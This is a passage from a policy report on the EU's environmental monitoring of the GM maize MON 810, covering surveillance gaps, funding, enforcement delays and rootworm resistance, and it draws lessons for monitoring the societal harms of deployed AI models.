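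According to Testbiotech's *Teosinte legal dossier*, the Commission asked Monsanto that June to report on the weed and expressed surprise that it had not already done so. Monsanto replied on 1 July, confirming that it knew about the plants. Testbiotech is a party to the dispute, but Devos and colleagues, writing for EFSA, also cite it when they describe where the concern came from.

EFSA examined the risk in 2016 and again in 2022, and set out the steps that would have to occur before any environmental harm. Teosinte would have to grow where farmers plant MON 810, flower at the same time and cross with it. The hybrids would then have to either harm insects that feed on them or survive and spread better than ordinary teosinte because of the toxin gene. EFSA rated the risk negligible because it concluded that each step was rare. The toxin would help a hybrid only where corn borers were abundant,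 and other conditions would still limit the hybrid's spread.

That conclusion rests on limited evidence. Devos and colleagues found 18 relevant publications, but none on whether hybrids with the gene would be more invasive or would harm other insects. The evidence did not show that any step was impossible. The assessment also assumed that the Spanish authorities would keep controlling the weed, for example by restricting maize in infested fields.

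In 2024 Spanish researchers published an attempt to cross MON 810 maize with teosinte from Spanish fields. They tested 15 plants over three years and obtained hybrids in only one year, from four of the five plants tested that year. The hybrids produced viable seed and about as much toxin as MON 810. In pots, they sometimes grew taller and thicker than teosinte. EFSA accepted that the two plants might cross more readily than it had assumed, but wanted evidence from fields. In *Transgenic maize cultivation in Spain* (2024), Testbiotech treated the same experiment as proof that EFSA had underestimated the risk. The experiment supports the claim that EFSA underestimated crossing, but it did not test whether the hybrids would spread in fields.

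The company's surveillance still has no good way to detect teosinte. Inf'OGM's *Mon810 maize and teosinte* reports that ANSES, the French food safety agency, criticized the question about weeds in the farmer survey. Farmers must say whether the five most abundant weeds in their MON 810 differ from those in their conventional maize. Teosinte may not be among the five. Even if it is, it may grow equally in both kinds of maize, in which case the farmer would correctly report no difference. The questionnaire can detect only differences between MON 810 and other maize, but this risk comes from a change in the surroundings of both.

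The company's literature search has a similar gap because its terms are specific to MON 810. For the 2022 season, it found no relevant papers on teosinte. EFSA searched for teosinte itself and found 18, although only two of those on European teosinte had used MON 810 as test material. The company's search for 2024 found one relevant paper on teosinte, but it may have missed others because "teosinte" was not among its search terms.

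EFSA has asked Bayer since 2021 to add the weed teosinte to the questionnaire and the search terms. Bayer had done neither by the 2024 season. It argues that teosinte is a general agronomic problem that affects all maize. The weed does affect all maize, but only maize with the toxin gene can pass that gene to it.

EFSA may well be right that the risk is negligible, but the case shows a serious weakness in the surveillance. The company has declined for years to add one question and one search term, which would take very little effort.

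### The argument over cutting back

By 2020, Monsanto's staff had concluded that the questionnaires were not worth the effort. Bertho and colleagues pointed out that ten years of interviews had produced many "as usual" answers and nothing that a complaint system could not have revealed. They proposed relying only on complaints and literature searches, which they considered proportionate to the risk.

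EFSA partly agreed about the questionnaires. Álvarez and colleagues wrote that the questionnaires had a "rather low cost–benefit ratio", but they rejected the proposal to replace them with the complaint system, because it had not been designed for monitoring and farmers had not been trained to use it that way. They wanted to keep the questionnaires until there was an alert system linked to the networks that already track crop pests, perhaps with incentives through EU farm subsidies.

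The company kept making the proposal, and EFSA kept giving much the same answer, for example in *Assessment of the 2019 post‐market environmental monitoring report* and *Assessment of the 2020 post‐market environmental monitoring report*. In 2024 EFSA said that the questionnaire must continue in Spain and resume in Portugal. In 2025 Messéan and colleagues still could not tell whether the complaint system was adequate, because the company had given too little information about it.

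In August 2026 EFSA moved towards the company's position. Messéan and colleagues now accept that general surveillance of MON 810 could concentrate on complaints and literature searches, given more than two decades without evidence of unexpected harm. The company would first have to set clear reporting thresholds, train farmers, explain why it excludes studies and add teosinte to its search terms. Pest-monitoring networks would supplement the complaints where appropriate. The same assessment still lists questionnaires in both Spain and Portugal as a priority, so EFSA has not yet released the company from them.

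There is a reasonable case for cutting back the present questionnaire. A questionnaire that cannot detect a harm on 2% of farms offers little protection, and the money could pay for something better. The argument that two decades have passed without evidence of harm is weaker. That record is good evidence that MON 810 has caused no large, common change that farmers would notice in their fields. It is much weaker evidence about rare effects, or effects beyond the field, because the monitoring tools were poor at detecting them.

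Dropping the questionnaires would remove the only tool that reaches a defined group of farmers, including those with nothing to report. Without such a group, nobody can calculate what share of farmers has a problem. A system based on complaints and published papers would also have no routine check on wildlife. It would be better to improve the complaint system first, measure how well it works, and then decide whether to drop the questionnaires.

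### Counterparts for AI

Each of these tools has a rough equivalent for AI. Developers need these equivalents as well as log analysis such as Clio, because logs do not show what happened after the conversation.

| Tool for crops | Counterpart for AI | Flaw likely to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer questionnaire | Regular survey of users and of organisations that deploy the model | Analysts dismiss rare harms as noise |
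| Complaint system | Feedback buttons, support requests and reporting channels | Users report what annoys them, not what harms them unnoticed or harms others |
| Environmental networks | Hospital records, school results, crime and employment statistics | The records do not show whether anyone used AI |
| Literature search | Search of research papers, public forums and incident databases | Search terms tied to one product miss wider evidence |

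Suppose a developer surveys 10,000 users and 20 say that a chatbot encouraged them to stop taking a prescribed medicine. That is 0.2% of answers, far below any threshold like the one for maize, but the same rate among 100 million users would mean 200,000 people. The developer should therefore follow up every serious answer and use percentages only for common effects, such as changes in how much time people spend with the product. A survey that only compares a new model with the previous one will also miss any harm that both cause, just as the maize questionnaire can miss a weed that grows in both kinds of field.

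Most complaints about AI will probably be about slow answers, refusals and obvious mistakes. Someone defrauded with the help of a model may not have an account with the developer. A reporting channel should therefore be open to non-users and give examples of what to report. The developer can test the channel by having staff submit realistic complaints and counting how many reach the safety team. Seed companies could have tested their system the same way, which would have given EFSA some evidence of whether it works.

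Public records are the best place to look for harm to people who never used the model, but someone has to add the information that connects the harm to a model. A hospital could ask patients admitted after a medication error whether they had taken advice from a chatbot, and which one, much as pollinator surveyors could be given a map of the MON 810 fields. The answers would be sensitive, so a health authority should probably hold them and give developers only totals. Hospitals also need to start asking before a harm becomes common, so that there is a baseline.

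Literature searches should start from the harm or the setting, as EFSA did with teosinte. A developer that searches only for the name of its own model will miss a study of eating disorders among users of a competitor's chatbot, even if both products give the same advice. It should search for chatbots and eating disorders, then test whether its own model behaves the same way. It should also apply the same quality checks to all studies, whether or not they find harm.

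Like Monsanto, AI developers will be tempted to cut back on surveillance, since most of it produces nothing of interest. Before dropping a tool, a developer should estimate how likely it was to detect a harm of a given size. Several years without a finding are a good reason to scale down a survey that had a 90% chance of revealing a problem affecting one user in 1,000, but a reason to replace the survey if that chance was 5%.

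## Who does the monitoring and who pays

The company that sells MON 810 maize is responsible for monitoring it, designs the monitoring, pays for most of it and writes the annual report. Different organisations could be legally responsible for monitoring, pay for it, collect the data and judge the results, but rules for modified crops usually leave everything except judging the results to the company.

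Responsibility for monitoring also differs from liability for damage. *Monitoring the commercial cultivation of Bt maize in Europe* (Wilhelm, Sanvido and colleagues, 2009) notes that EU environmental liability law defines damage as a measurable adverse change in a natural resource. A company that may have to pay for such damage has a financial reason to measure less carefully.

The table compares six arrangements. Most of the rules do not cover payment, so we assume that each organisation pays for its own work.

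| Arrangement | Who is responsible | Who collects data | Who pays | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MON 810 in Spain | Authorisation holder | Survey firm, laboratories, seed companies | Authorisation holder | EFSA advises, the Commission decides |
| MON 810 in Portugal | Authorisation holder | Mostly public authorities | Mostly the state | EFSA advises, the Commission decides |
| GM crops imported into the EU | Authorisation holder | Traders and processors | Industry | EFSA advises, the Commission decides |
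| Bt crops in the US | Company that registered the crop | The company | The company | Environmental Protection Agency |
| Stray modified plants in Switzerland | Federal environment office | The same office | The state | Federal office and cantons |
| GM crops in South Africa | Permit holder and a public biodiversity institute | Both | Both | Regulator and minister |

### Companies, contractors and traders

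Companies in the EU can hire others to do their monitoring. For the 2024 season, an agricultural data firm interviewed Spanish farmers about MON 810 maize in July 2024 and January 2025. The company that hired the firm still controlled the questionnaire, so using an outside interviewer could not make up for a question the company had left out.

EFSA judges the science but cannot impose a better monitoring plan. It explains in its *Assessment of genetically modified Maize MON 87429 for food and feed uses* that monitoring is part of risk management, so the final adoption of a plan is outside its mandate.

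In Portugal, surveys by public authorities have replaced the company's own. The company's reasons were that Portuguese farmers grew only 1.3% of the EU's MON 810 in 2024 and that the authorities already ran surveys. Messéan and colleagues rejected this arrangement, which was in its third year. The official inspections and surveys mainly cover compliance and farmers' perceptions, and lack the detail needed to detect unexpected harm. The guidance notes from the Council of the European Union state that official monitoring is "not a substitute" for the company's plan, although it may form part of the plan if those involved agree. Data from a public authority may be more independent, but they are of little use for general surveillance if the authority collected them for another purpose.

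For imported crops, the authorisation holder depends on businesses that handle the grain for monitoring. One company filed nine annual reports on a modified oilseed rape, covering July 2014 to June 2023, according to EFSA's *Assessment of genetically modified oilseed rape MON 88302 for renewal authorisation*. Importers and processors supplied the observations through a central system that the industry association EuropaBio set up.

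In *Post-Market Environmental Monitoring (PMEM) for food/feed import authorisations* (2023), slides for a meeting with EFSA, the industry called this system fit for purpose and reported no adverse effects from any imported product. It also argued that an accidental seed spill is not in itself an adverse effect. Under that definition, a processor that found modified oilseed rape growing on its premises and removed it could have no adverse effect to report.

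The French food safety agency, ANSES, examined the port area of Rouen and, according to Inf'OGM, concluded that the processor Saipol's internal procedures did not allow it to follow the monitoring plan for modified oilseed rape or to prevent seed from spreading. The company responsible for a plan may therefore have little control over the people who carry it out.

### Surveys by the state

Swiss law gives more of the work to public authorities. *Monitoring of genetically modified organisms in the environment*, from the Federal Office for the Environment (FOEN), summarises the rules. FOEN must set up a monitoring system and carry out surveys. The cantons, Switzerland's regional governments, order measures to control stray modified organisms.

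A public survey can cover places where no company has a duty to look. In 2011 and 2012, researchers found weedkiller-tolerant oilseed rape growing wild at four Swiss sites, in port areas and along railway lines, although Switzerland banned its cultivation and the import of its seed. No company had approval to grow the plant there, so none had a duty to monitor it. Japan's government has also surveyed oilseed rape around ports.

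Public monitoring depends on budgets that may lapse. The National Research Council committee described an American grant programme that had $3.4 million for biotechnology risk management in fiscal year 2000, but the Department of Agriculture might not repeat this funding. Proposals to check whether pre-approval assessments had been right could fit the aims of neither this programme nor the department's other one. Such research also needs longer grants than usual.

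Even where public data exist, monitors may be unable to use them. Germany had about 100 agricultural and environmental surveillance programmes when Wilhelm and colleagues wrote, but technical obstacles and institutional policies hindered access to their data. Researchers on a German project concluded that combining the raw data with farmers' answers was hardly manageable or affordable. There was also no legal framework for coordinating GMO monitoring data between member states, according to an EU working document published by BfN, Germany's nature conservation agency.

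### African rules

Many African countries leave monitoring mainly to the applicant. *Regulatory provisions for post-release monitoring of genetically modified organisms in Africa* (Njagi, Muriuki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the rules of 26 countries and surveyed regulators in those that grow GM crops. The team includes staff of Kenya's biosafety regulator. In the paper's tables, which cover 25 countries, the applicant has the main duty in 11, a public body has it in three (Ghana, Burkina Faso and South Africa), and no responsible party is listed for the other 11.

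Some of these entries are uncertain. For Ethiopia, the table lists the applicant as responsible for monitoring, but the survey found that the regulator is responsible. In Ghana, the biosafety authority is responsible for overall monitoring by law, while applicants are to collect information continually under the country's guidelines. Of the 26 countries, 24 provide for monitoring in law, but only Kenya and South Africa explain how to do it.

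Several laws also impose duties that few companies could fulfil. Nigeria, Zambia and Sudan require 150 years of monitoring for modified trees, and Sudan's law lets its biosafety council make the applicant pay for observation. Zambia's law passes the duty to the applicant's successor, but there may not be one.

In February 2012, experts working under the UN's Cartagena Protocol on biosafety drafted international guidance on monitoring living modified organisms (LMOs). The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Monitoring of LMOs released into the environment* (2012) expressly left aside who is responsible for monitoring and who pays for it. But it advised countries to check that they had the staff and money to complete a monitoring plan.

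Njagi and colleagues recommend a network in which the applicant keeps the main responsibility, other organisations contribute and the national authority coordinates. This would make better use of scarce expertise, but the authority would still need money to coordinate the network and check the results.

### What monitoring costs

A reliable published figure for the cost of monitoring one modified crop is hard to find. Wilhelm and colleagues call farmer questionnaires economical but give no amount. One of these researchers worked for BioMath, which helped analyse Monsanto's questionnaires.

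Costs rise steeply when a programme has to detect small effects. Wilhelm and colleagues estimate that a practical butterfly survey would detect only changes above 30%, even in the most abundant species. EFSA's risk assessment for MON 810 considered effects on less than 1% of a population. As in the corn borer tests, sensitivity improves with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a 10% change instead of 30% would take about nine times as many sites, and a 1% change about 900 times as many.

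Spending on American fisheries data gives a rough idea of what monitoring costs in another field. The National Research Council committee estimated it at about $45 million a year, based on figures for 1999. That was about 0.1% of the annual value of the harvest, which the committee put at $45.7 billion, including wider economic effects. The true share was higher, because the largest item, $28.8 million for ship time, excluded staff and analysis.

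The people who use a resource can pay for monitoring it. American hunters fund many surveys of ducks and geese by buying duck stamps, and the government uses the results to set each year's hunting limits. The hunters benefit, since overhunting would leave them fewer birds the next year. A similar charge on modified seed could pay for resistance monitoring, which protects a product that farmers want to keep using.

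The committee thought a separate network of trained observers for modified crops would be too expensive. It suggested giving agricultural advisers and other people already working in the field a workshop of a day or less on what to look for. This would cost much less, but the advisers would have little time to investigate anything unusual.

### Whose interests the monitoring serves

There are good reasons to make the company do the monitoring. It knows the product, has access to the seed and test materials, and profits from the activity that creates the risk. In a country with a small regulator, nobody else may have the necessary skills.

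The conflict of interest is worse for some harms than for others. Resistance in corn borers would ruin MON 810 as a product, so its seller has a commercial reason to detect it early. The seller's interests are still mixed, because a confirmed case could lead to restrictions on sales. A decline in butterflies would cost the seller nothing unless somebody discovered it and connected it to the maize. The company tests corn borers every year but dropped its questions about wildlife in 2022. That fits the difference in incentives but does not prove a motive, because wildlife is also harder to monitor.

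Public bodies have conflicts of interest too. EFSA assessed the risks of MON 810, so evidence of serious harm would reflect badly on its earlier work. South Africa partly avoids this problem because its National Biodiversity Institute monitors the effects of GMOs on biodiversity and reports directly to a minister, while permit holders report separately to the regulator. But Njagi and colleagues could not establish whether the institute reports regularly or whether anyone uses its findings in decisions.

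### Who could monitor AI

Only the developer or another company hosting an AI model can collect its logs, but outsiders could decide what to search for and check the results. The organisations that deploy the model, such as hospitals and schools, see more of its effects than the company hosting it does. Regulators usually have neither the logs nor information about the effects.

An independent monitor could ask the developer to run a search and return only totals, so it would not need to read users' conversations. To check the result, the monitor could use test accounts to plant known cases, such as 200 conversations about stopping a prescribed medicine, and count how many the search found. The developer must not know which accounts belong to the monitor, because it could then make sure the search finds those conversations.

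Developers have commercial reasons to look for faults that drive customers away, such as wrong answers and stolen accounts. But emotional dependence may increase use and revenue, so an outside body should lead the monitoring for it. The developer would still supply the data, but would not define dependence or decide when to stop monitoring.

A public body is also better placed to study harms that involve several developers. Wilhelm and colleagues expected that if farmers in one region grew modified plants from several companies, it would be hard to trace an environmental change to any one company. Participants in a 2008 seminar therefore suggested that independent public bodies combine and analyse the data. Similarly, a teenager may use three chatbots, and none of the developers could measure their combined effect from its own logs.

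Deployers should have a smaller task that suits their position. A school cannot design a study of lost skills, but it can record which AI tools its pupils use and report unusual changes. As with the agricultural advisers, a short training session would help staff recognise what is worth reporting.

Some models will have no developer that a regulator can reach. The developer may be abroad or out of business, or strangers may have modified an open-weight model. A public body would then have to do the monitoring, as with the stray oilseed rape in Switzerland.

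### Paying for AI monitoring

Developers should pay for searching their own logs, because they control the systems and the cost rises with the use that creates the risk. But Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without suitable incentives. It would be better for the law to require a detection limit for each important harm than only a minimum budget, which a developer could spend on searches unlikely to find anything. The developer could choose the cheapest way of meeting each limit.

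Taxpayers could fund work that also has other uses, such as health and employment surveys with added questions about AI. Governments also need to pay for baseline measurements before a product becomes common, when there may be no developer to charge. Relying on public money for everything would be risky, because a government could cut the budget after a few years without problems. It may also want its country's AI companies to succeed, which gives it a conflict of interest too.

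A levy would make the industry pay for monitoring without letting each company control it. The EU already charges an annual supervisory fee to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The fee covers the Commission's costs under the Digital Services Act, and no company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year. A cap based on profit would suit AI badly. Under the same cap, a developer with €10 billion in profit would pay at most €5 million, and a developer with no profit would pay nothing, even if it had €50 billion in sales and many users.

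An AI levy should therefore depend on sales or use. At 0.1% of sales, the share that American fisheries data cost, a developer with $50 billion in annual sales would pay $50 million. This only indicates the scale, because nobody has established what adequate AI monitoring costs. The levy should not rise with the number of incidents a company reports, because that would penalise honest reporting. Lawmakers should also put the formula in the law itself. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act.

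Independent monitors need money and access. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit and to give the auditors access to their data and premises. However, each platform chooses its own auditor, and an auditor who hopes to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. American fisheries have used independent monitors for longer, sending observers on fishing boats to record the catch. In 1999 the government spent $9.2 million on observer programmes, and private industry contributed about $10 million.

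Under the best arrangement for frontier AI, developers would fund their own log searches, and a levy would pay for independent monitors whom the regulator appoints for fixed terms. The monitors would have a legal right to search the logs and to publish their findings without the developer's approval. A team at the regulator that had no part in earlier decisions about the model would judge the results.

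Monitoring open-weight models requires a different source of funds, because their developers may earn nothing when other people use them. Cloud companies that charge customers for running these models could pay the levy on that income. People who run a model on their own computers would pay nothing, so general taxation would have to cover the rest of the cost.

Some of the levy should go into a reserve. African laws that require 150 years of monitoring do not specify who pays if the company closes, and AI companies may close much sooner. If a developer pays into the reserve while its model is earning money, a public body can use those funds to continue the monitoring after the developer closes.

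## Reporting, review and enforcement

EFSA publishes its assessment of each MON 810 monitoring report more than a year after the reporting period ends. EFSA can only recommend improvements, and the company has left many of them undone for years without losing the right to sell seed.

### A 13-month delay

EFSA published its assessment of the report on the 2024 season, which covered the year to June 2025, on 3 August 2026, 399 days after the reporting period ended. Bayer took almost five months to deliver the report, in November 2025, and the Commission waited another ten weeks before asking EFSA to evaluate it. Collectors had gathered the corn borers for the resistance tests at the end of the 2024 season, nearly two years before EFSA published its assessment.

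EFSA began its evaluation without all the information. According to Messéan and colleagues, Bayer sent additional material in May, and documents from the Spanish authorities arrived in February, May and June. The timetable for the 2022 season was much the same. The Commission received the report for that season on 16 November 2023 and asked EFSA to evaluate it on 30 January 2024. EFSA published its evaluation on 22 August, 419 days after the reporting period ended.

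Corrections take even longer, and EFSA may need three years to check whether a change it asked for has worked. EFSA published its advice in August 2026, when that year's season was well under way, so the first full season in which Bayer could follow the advice is 2027. If the timetable stays the same, the Commission will receive the report on that season in November 2028, and EFSA will publish its assessment in August 2029.

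A yearly report is reasonable for a crop that farmers sow once a year, but much of the 13-month delay afterwards is avoidable. Bayer could send the insect results as soon as the laboratories have them. The Commission makes nearly the same request to EFSA every year, so it could save ten weeks by making a standing request.

### Advice without enforcement

EFSA has criticised the monitoring methods in its assessment of every season since 2009. For the 2009 season, it found no harm from the maize but several shortcomings in how the company had looked for harm. The full assessment, *Scientific Opinion on the annual Post-Market Environmental Monitoring (PMEM) report*, added to the recommendations EFSA had made when it reviewed the application to renew the approval.

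The assessment of August 2026 lists 23 recommendations, and EFSA had made 22 of them before. The table shows what became of five.

| EFSA's recommendation | Dates from | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each sampling zone with the 99% standard separately | 2015 | The company still tests the zones together |
| Replace the yearly resistance tests with F2 screens | 2018 | The company has agreed for the Mediterranean corn borer, from 2025, but not for the European corn borer |
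| Recalculate the test dose for the Mediterranean corn borer | 2021 | Not done; EFSA now asks for it only if the company uses the test again |
| Ask farmers about teosinte | 2021 | The company considers the weed irrelevant |
| Interview farmers in Portugal | 2024 | The company still relies on official surveys |

The company took seven years to agree to F2 screens, and then only for one of the two pests. By then the yearly results had worsened, and the 2022 average for the Mediterranean corn borer was the lowest since the tests began in 2016. That result may have influenced the company more than hearing the same advice again.

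The company's position on teosinte hardened. In its report on the 2022 season, it had "taken note" of EFSA's recommendations. Two years later, it said that extra reporting on the weed would add little.

Bayer has accepted some advice. Besides starting its interviews earlier in the season, in 2022 it began asking farmers which varieties they were comparing. It also added a control population to its leaf tests of the European corn borer, a change EFSA had wanted for years.

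The Commission asked Bayer what it was doing about the rest. In a letter that the Commission passed to EFSA in May 2024, Bayer replied that collecting more insects was not feasible and that F2 screens would be disproportionate. It also called EFSA's recommendations on general surveillance unsubstantiated, saying that they disregarded the low risk shown by 15 years of monitoring reports. Messéan and colleagues replied that general surveillance needs a robust method to find harms that the risk assessment did not foresee, and that the existing method was not good enough. They also objected that Bayer had neither explained why the screens were disproportionate nor proposed another method that was sensitive enough.

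Bayer's argument about low risk is partly circular, because it relies on results from the same monitoring that EFSA was criticising. Its argument about the practical difficulties is stronger, since EFSA accepts that corn borers are hard to find.

A company should be able to challenge a reviewer's advice, since reviewers can ask for things that cost too much or do not work. But someone then has to decide who is right. In this case the Commission asked for an explanation, Bayer gave one, and EFSA rejected it. In 2026 EFSA was still complaining that the company often responded to recommendations only by arguing that they were not feasible.

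### The undecided renewal

The Commission has little leverage over Bayer because the 1998 approval to grow MON 810 was granted before monitoring plans became compulsory, although Monsanto offered at the time to report on resistance. It is hard to see which condition of the approval Bayer would breach by using a poor questionnaire.

Renewal was supposed to close this gap. Monsanto applied for it in April 2007, and EFSA gave a favourable opinion in June 2009. Inf'OGM reports that the Commission did not put a proposal to the member states until January 2017, when they failed to reach a majority for or against it. They failed again at the appeal stage in March. Since then the Commission has been free to decide alone, with no legal deadline. In October 2024 it told Inf'OGM that it "reflects on the way forward".

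Sources disagree about how long MON 810 was originally authorised for. Inf'OGM describes a ten-year authorisation that would have expired in 2008. In a reply printed in the Bundestag's *Monitoring von Genmais MON 810 verbessern* (2008), the German government told parliament that the approval initially had no time limit. On either account, the approval now continues until the Commission decides, because the food and feed regulation automatically extends an authorisation when a decision is delayed through no fault of the holder.

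The Commission has shown that it can act without the member states' agreement. The 1998 approval covered both import and cultivation, as Monsanto (2007) noted in its renewal application, but in March 2016 the company asked the Commission to consider cultivation separately. The member states could not agree on import either, and the Commission renewed that part anyway. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/1207* (2017) allowed import for ten years and required the company to follow a monitoring plan and report annually. The Commission replaced this decision with a new renewal in 2024. Bayer therefore has a binding monitoring plan for imported MON 810 grain, but not for the maize growing in Spanish fields, where insects and wild plants are far more exposed to it.

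Politics probably explains much of the difference. By the end of 2015, 18 of today's member states had excluded all or part of their territory from the approval to grow the maize. Renewing the approval would anger some of those governments, and refusing would end the only commercial cultivation of a GM crop in the EU. Inf'OGM suspects that leaving the renewal undecided suits both the Commission and Bayer. The Commission has not confirmed this, but Bayer can go on selling seed without accepting new conditions.

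Automatic extension is fair to a company that has done everything asked of it, because otherwise a slow regulator could put it out of business. But the extension could be limited to companies that have carried out the reviewer's most important recommendations on monitoring. Bayer would then have had a reason to act on them even while the Commission hesitated.

### How Germany obtained a plan

Germany took stronger action on 27 April 2007, when the Federal Office of Consumer Protection and Food Safety (BVL) banned the sale of MON 810 seed for commercial planting until Monsanto submitted a monitoring plan that satisfied Annex VII. The order, reproduced in French in Inf'OGM's *Allemagne* (2007), lists nine subjects that the plan had to cover, including spilled grain, toxin in the soil, effects on other species, new pests and changes in pesticide use.

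The order took effect immediately, but it came around sowing time and did not stop that year's crop. German farmers grew 2,685 hectares of MON 810 in 2007, nearly three times as much as in 2006. But the order threatened the next season's sales. Monsanto wrote to the BVL in August, November and December, and the BVL lifted the suspension in early December, a little over seven months after the dispute began. Monsanto's *Anbau von gentechnisch verändertem Mais in Deutschland weiterhin gesichert* (2007) assured farmers that they could plant the maize in 2008.

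The plan itself was weak. Monsanto's *2008 German Network Monitoring* (2009) explains that the company agreed to read the yearly publications of five networks that monitored game, birds, butterflies, bees and soil. It would ask for their raw data only if it found sound scientific signs of harm. Members of parliament objected that statisticians, the federal nature conservation agency and some of the people who collected the data considered the networks unsuitable without changes. The BVL thought that they could be suitable. Monsanto conceded in its first report that it did not expect so small an area of MON 810 to affect anything the networks measured, but considered the exercise useful preparation for larger plantings.

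Nobody ruled on whether the plan was adequate under EU law. The German government said this question belonged to the renewal procedure, which is still unfinished. No court tested the BVL's power to demand a plan either. Monsanto argued that monitoring duties applied only to new approvals and renewals, but settled with the BVL to avoid going to court.

The arrangement lasted one growing season. In April 2009 the agriculture minister, Ilse Aigner, stopped the cultivation of MON 810, saying she had "legitimate reasons" to consider it a danger to the environment. According to FeedNavigator's *Monsanto files suit against Germany over GM ban* (2009), farmers had planned to grow it on 3,600 hectares that year. Monsanto sued, but in May a higher court refused to lift the ban, the seed-industry news site SeedQuest reported.

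Stopping sales produced a monitoring plan much faster than EFSA's advice has produced improvements. But the plan was not good, because the BVL had listed the subjects to cover without specifying how small an effect the monitoring had to detect. A regulator that can block sales also needs a standard for deciding when to allow them again.

### When monitoring may end

A regulator can fix the length of monitoring in advance, set a date for reviewing it, or exempt some products from the start. Each choice needs a rule for what happens if the evidence differs from what the regulator expected.

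Fixed periods are simple, but they often have little to do with how long a harm takes to appear. Examples are the ten years of an EU authorisation and the 150 years that some African laws require for modified trees.

The planned F2 screens offer a better model, because EFSA wants each result to help determine when the next screen takes place. The company can wait longer if resistance genes remain rare, but must repeat the screen sooner if they become more common.

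Exemptions save money where monitoring would produce no useful information. The EU's new law on plants from new genomic techniques applies from July 2028. It exempts some of these plants from GMO law and lets applicants for the others argue for omitting the monitoring plan.

Letting applicants argue that they need no monitoring plan is risky, because they do so before selling the product widely. EFSA, by contrast, proposed reducing the surveillance of MON 810 after more than two decades of cultivation. If a company leaves out a plan because it expects farmers to grow only a few hundred hectares, the exemption should end when they grow 50,000. To apply this rule, the regulator would need planting figures even for crops that nobody is monitoring.

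Companies can also cut monitoring without permission, as Bayer did with its interviews in Portugal. Monitoring rules should therefore state that every part of a plan continues until the regulator agrees in writing to end it. The company should have to show what the discontinued part could have detected and what will replace it.

### What AI regulators can enforce

On the MON 810 timetable, a fault that arose at the start of a reporting year might not appear in a published assessment for 25 months. An AI developer could replace its model several times in that time. Reports on AI should therefore be tied to releases as well as fixed dates, with a short report in the first weeks after a new model comes out and another after any major update.

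Full analyses can be less frequent than brief reports. In 2009, Monsanto cited EFSA guidance under which yearly reports needed only to confirm that the monitoring had taken place and summarise the main results, while a comprehensive report could follow every third year. Three years would be far too long for AI, but a brief report every month and a thorough one every six months would give reviewers time to examine the methods without delaying news of a problem.

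Existing AI rules contain some of the powers that EFSA lacks.

| Rules | Regular reports | Ways to force a correction | Permission that can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, frontier models | Every six months for the most capable models of companies that signed the Code of Practice, with exceptions | The Commission can ask for a model's restriction, withdrawal or recall, and fine a developer that refuses | None |
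| EU, high-risk systems | No fixed interval | National authorities can require correction, withdrawal or recall | Certificates lasting up to four or five years, for systems that need outside assessment |
| California, SB 53 | Every three months by default, on risks from internal use | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking the developer's own published framework | None |

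The Commission can fine the developer of a frontier model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But most of EFSA's complaints about GMO monitoring concern methods, such as a sample that is too small or a missing question. The AI Act sets no detection limits for frontier models, so a developer could dispute whether a similar weakness in its monitoring breaks the law. California can penalise developers for not following their own frameworks, but that gives them a reason to promise little.

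When a reviewer criticises a developer's monitoring, an AI regulator should be able to order a correction by a set deadline. The developer could make the correction or propose another method that detects the same harm at least as well. If the two sides still disagreed, an official who had not written the review would decide within a fixed time, perhaps a month. The developer could still raise objections like Bayer's about the difficulty of collecting insects, but could not simply repeat them every year.

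Publication helps outsiders check whether any of this is happening. The Commission posts the MON 810 reports online, and EFSA's list gives the date of most recommendations, so anyone can see how long the company has taken to act on them. But publication can be slow. In 2008, German members of parliament complained that monitoring reports on three other modified maizes, complete since December 2007, had still not been published.

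AI developers publish less of this material. Signatories of the Code of Practice send full safety reports to the AI Office but need to publish only summaries, and only where these help manage systemic risks. California exempts the summaries of internal risk from its public records law. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed account of how a safeguard failed could help someone defeat it. A regulator could still publish a list of outstanding corrections, with the date of each and a general description that reveals nothing dangerous.

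No law described here makes a frontier developer's right to offer a model depend on adequate monitoring. Lawmakers could create a licence that expires, but regulators might hesitate to let it lapse for a model that hospitals and businesses rely on, much as the Commission has hesitated over MON 810. Blocking the developer's next release would be a more credible penalty. Existing customers would keep the service, while the developer would lose money and time until it made the important correction that was overdue. Germany put similar pressure on Monsanto by holding up the following season's seed.

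If the regulator misses its own deadline, the law should also let a developer that has made every correction release its next model. But if an important correction is overdue, the block on that release should stay in place until the regulator lifts it.

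## Acting on a warning sign

In two cases involving genetically modified maize, people noticed a problem early, and most of the delay came afterwards. Farmers in Iowa reported in 2009 that beetle larvae were eating the roots of a maize engineered to kill them, but American regulators did not change their rules on such damage until 2016. In Girona, in north-eastern Spain, corn borers unexpectedly damaged MON 810 maize in 2021, and three years later the company selling it was still doing little more than its usual tests.

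### Corn rootworm in the United States

The western corn rootworm is a beetle whose larvae feed on maize roots. In 2003 Monsanto began selling maize that makes Cry3Bb1, a Bt toxin aimed at those larvae. The EPA's *Bt Cry3Bb1 Corn Biopesticide Registration Action Document* (2007) lists the conditions of registration, including a 20% refuge, resistance monitoring and a remedial action plan in case resistance appeared.

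Aaron Gassmann, an entomologist at Iowa State University, explains in *Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm* (2021) why the refuge was likely to work less well for rootworms than for corn borers. None of the rootworm toxins reaches a high dose, so larvae with a single resistance allele can survive. Most adults move only about 40 metres a day, and females often mate near the plant where they emerged, so resistant beetles meet fewer partners from the refuge. Resistance alleles were also probably common from the start. Monsanto had estimated their frequency at 1%, which the EPA accepted in 2004, but a later analysis of laboratory experiments put it between 5% and 20%.

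In the summer of 2009, farmers told the university's advisory service about severe damage to Cry3Bb1 maize. Gassmann's team collected beetles from four damaged fields that had each grown this maize for at least three years running. Rootworm eggs need months of cold before they hatch, so the team could not test the larvae until 2010. In July 2011, Gassmann, Petzold-Maxwell and colleagues published the results in *Field-Evolved Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm*. After correction for deaths on ordinary maize, 52% of larvae from the damaged fields survived on Cry3Bb1 plants, against 17% from five comparison fields. The study was small, but survival rose with the number of years a field had grown the maize.

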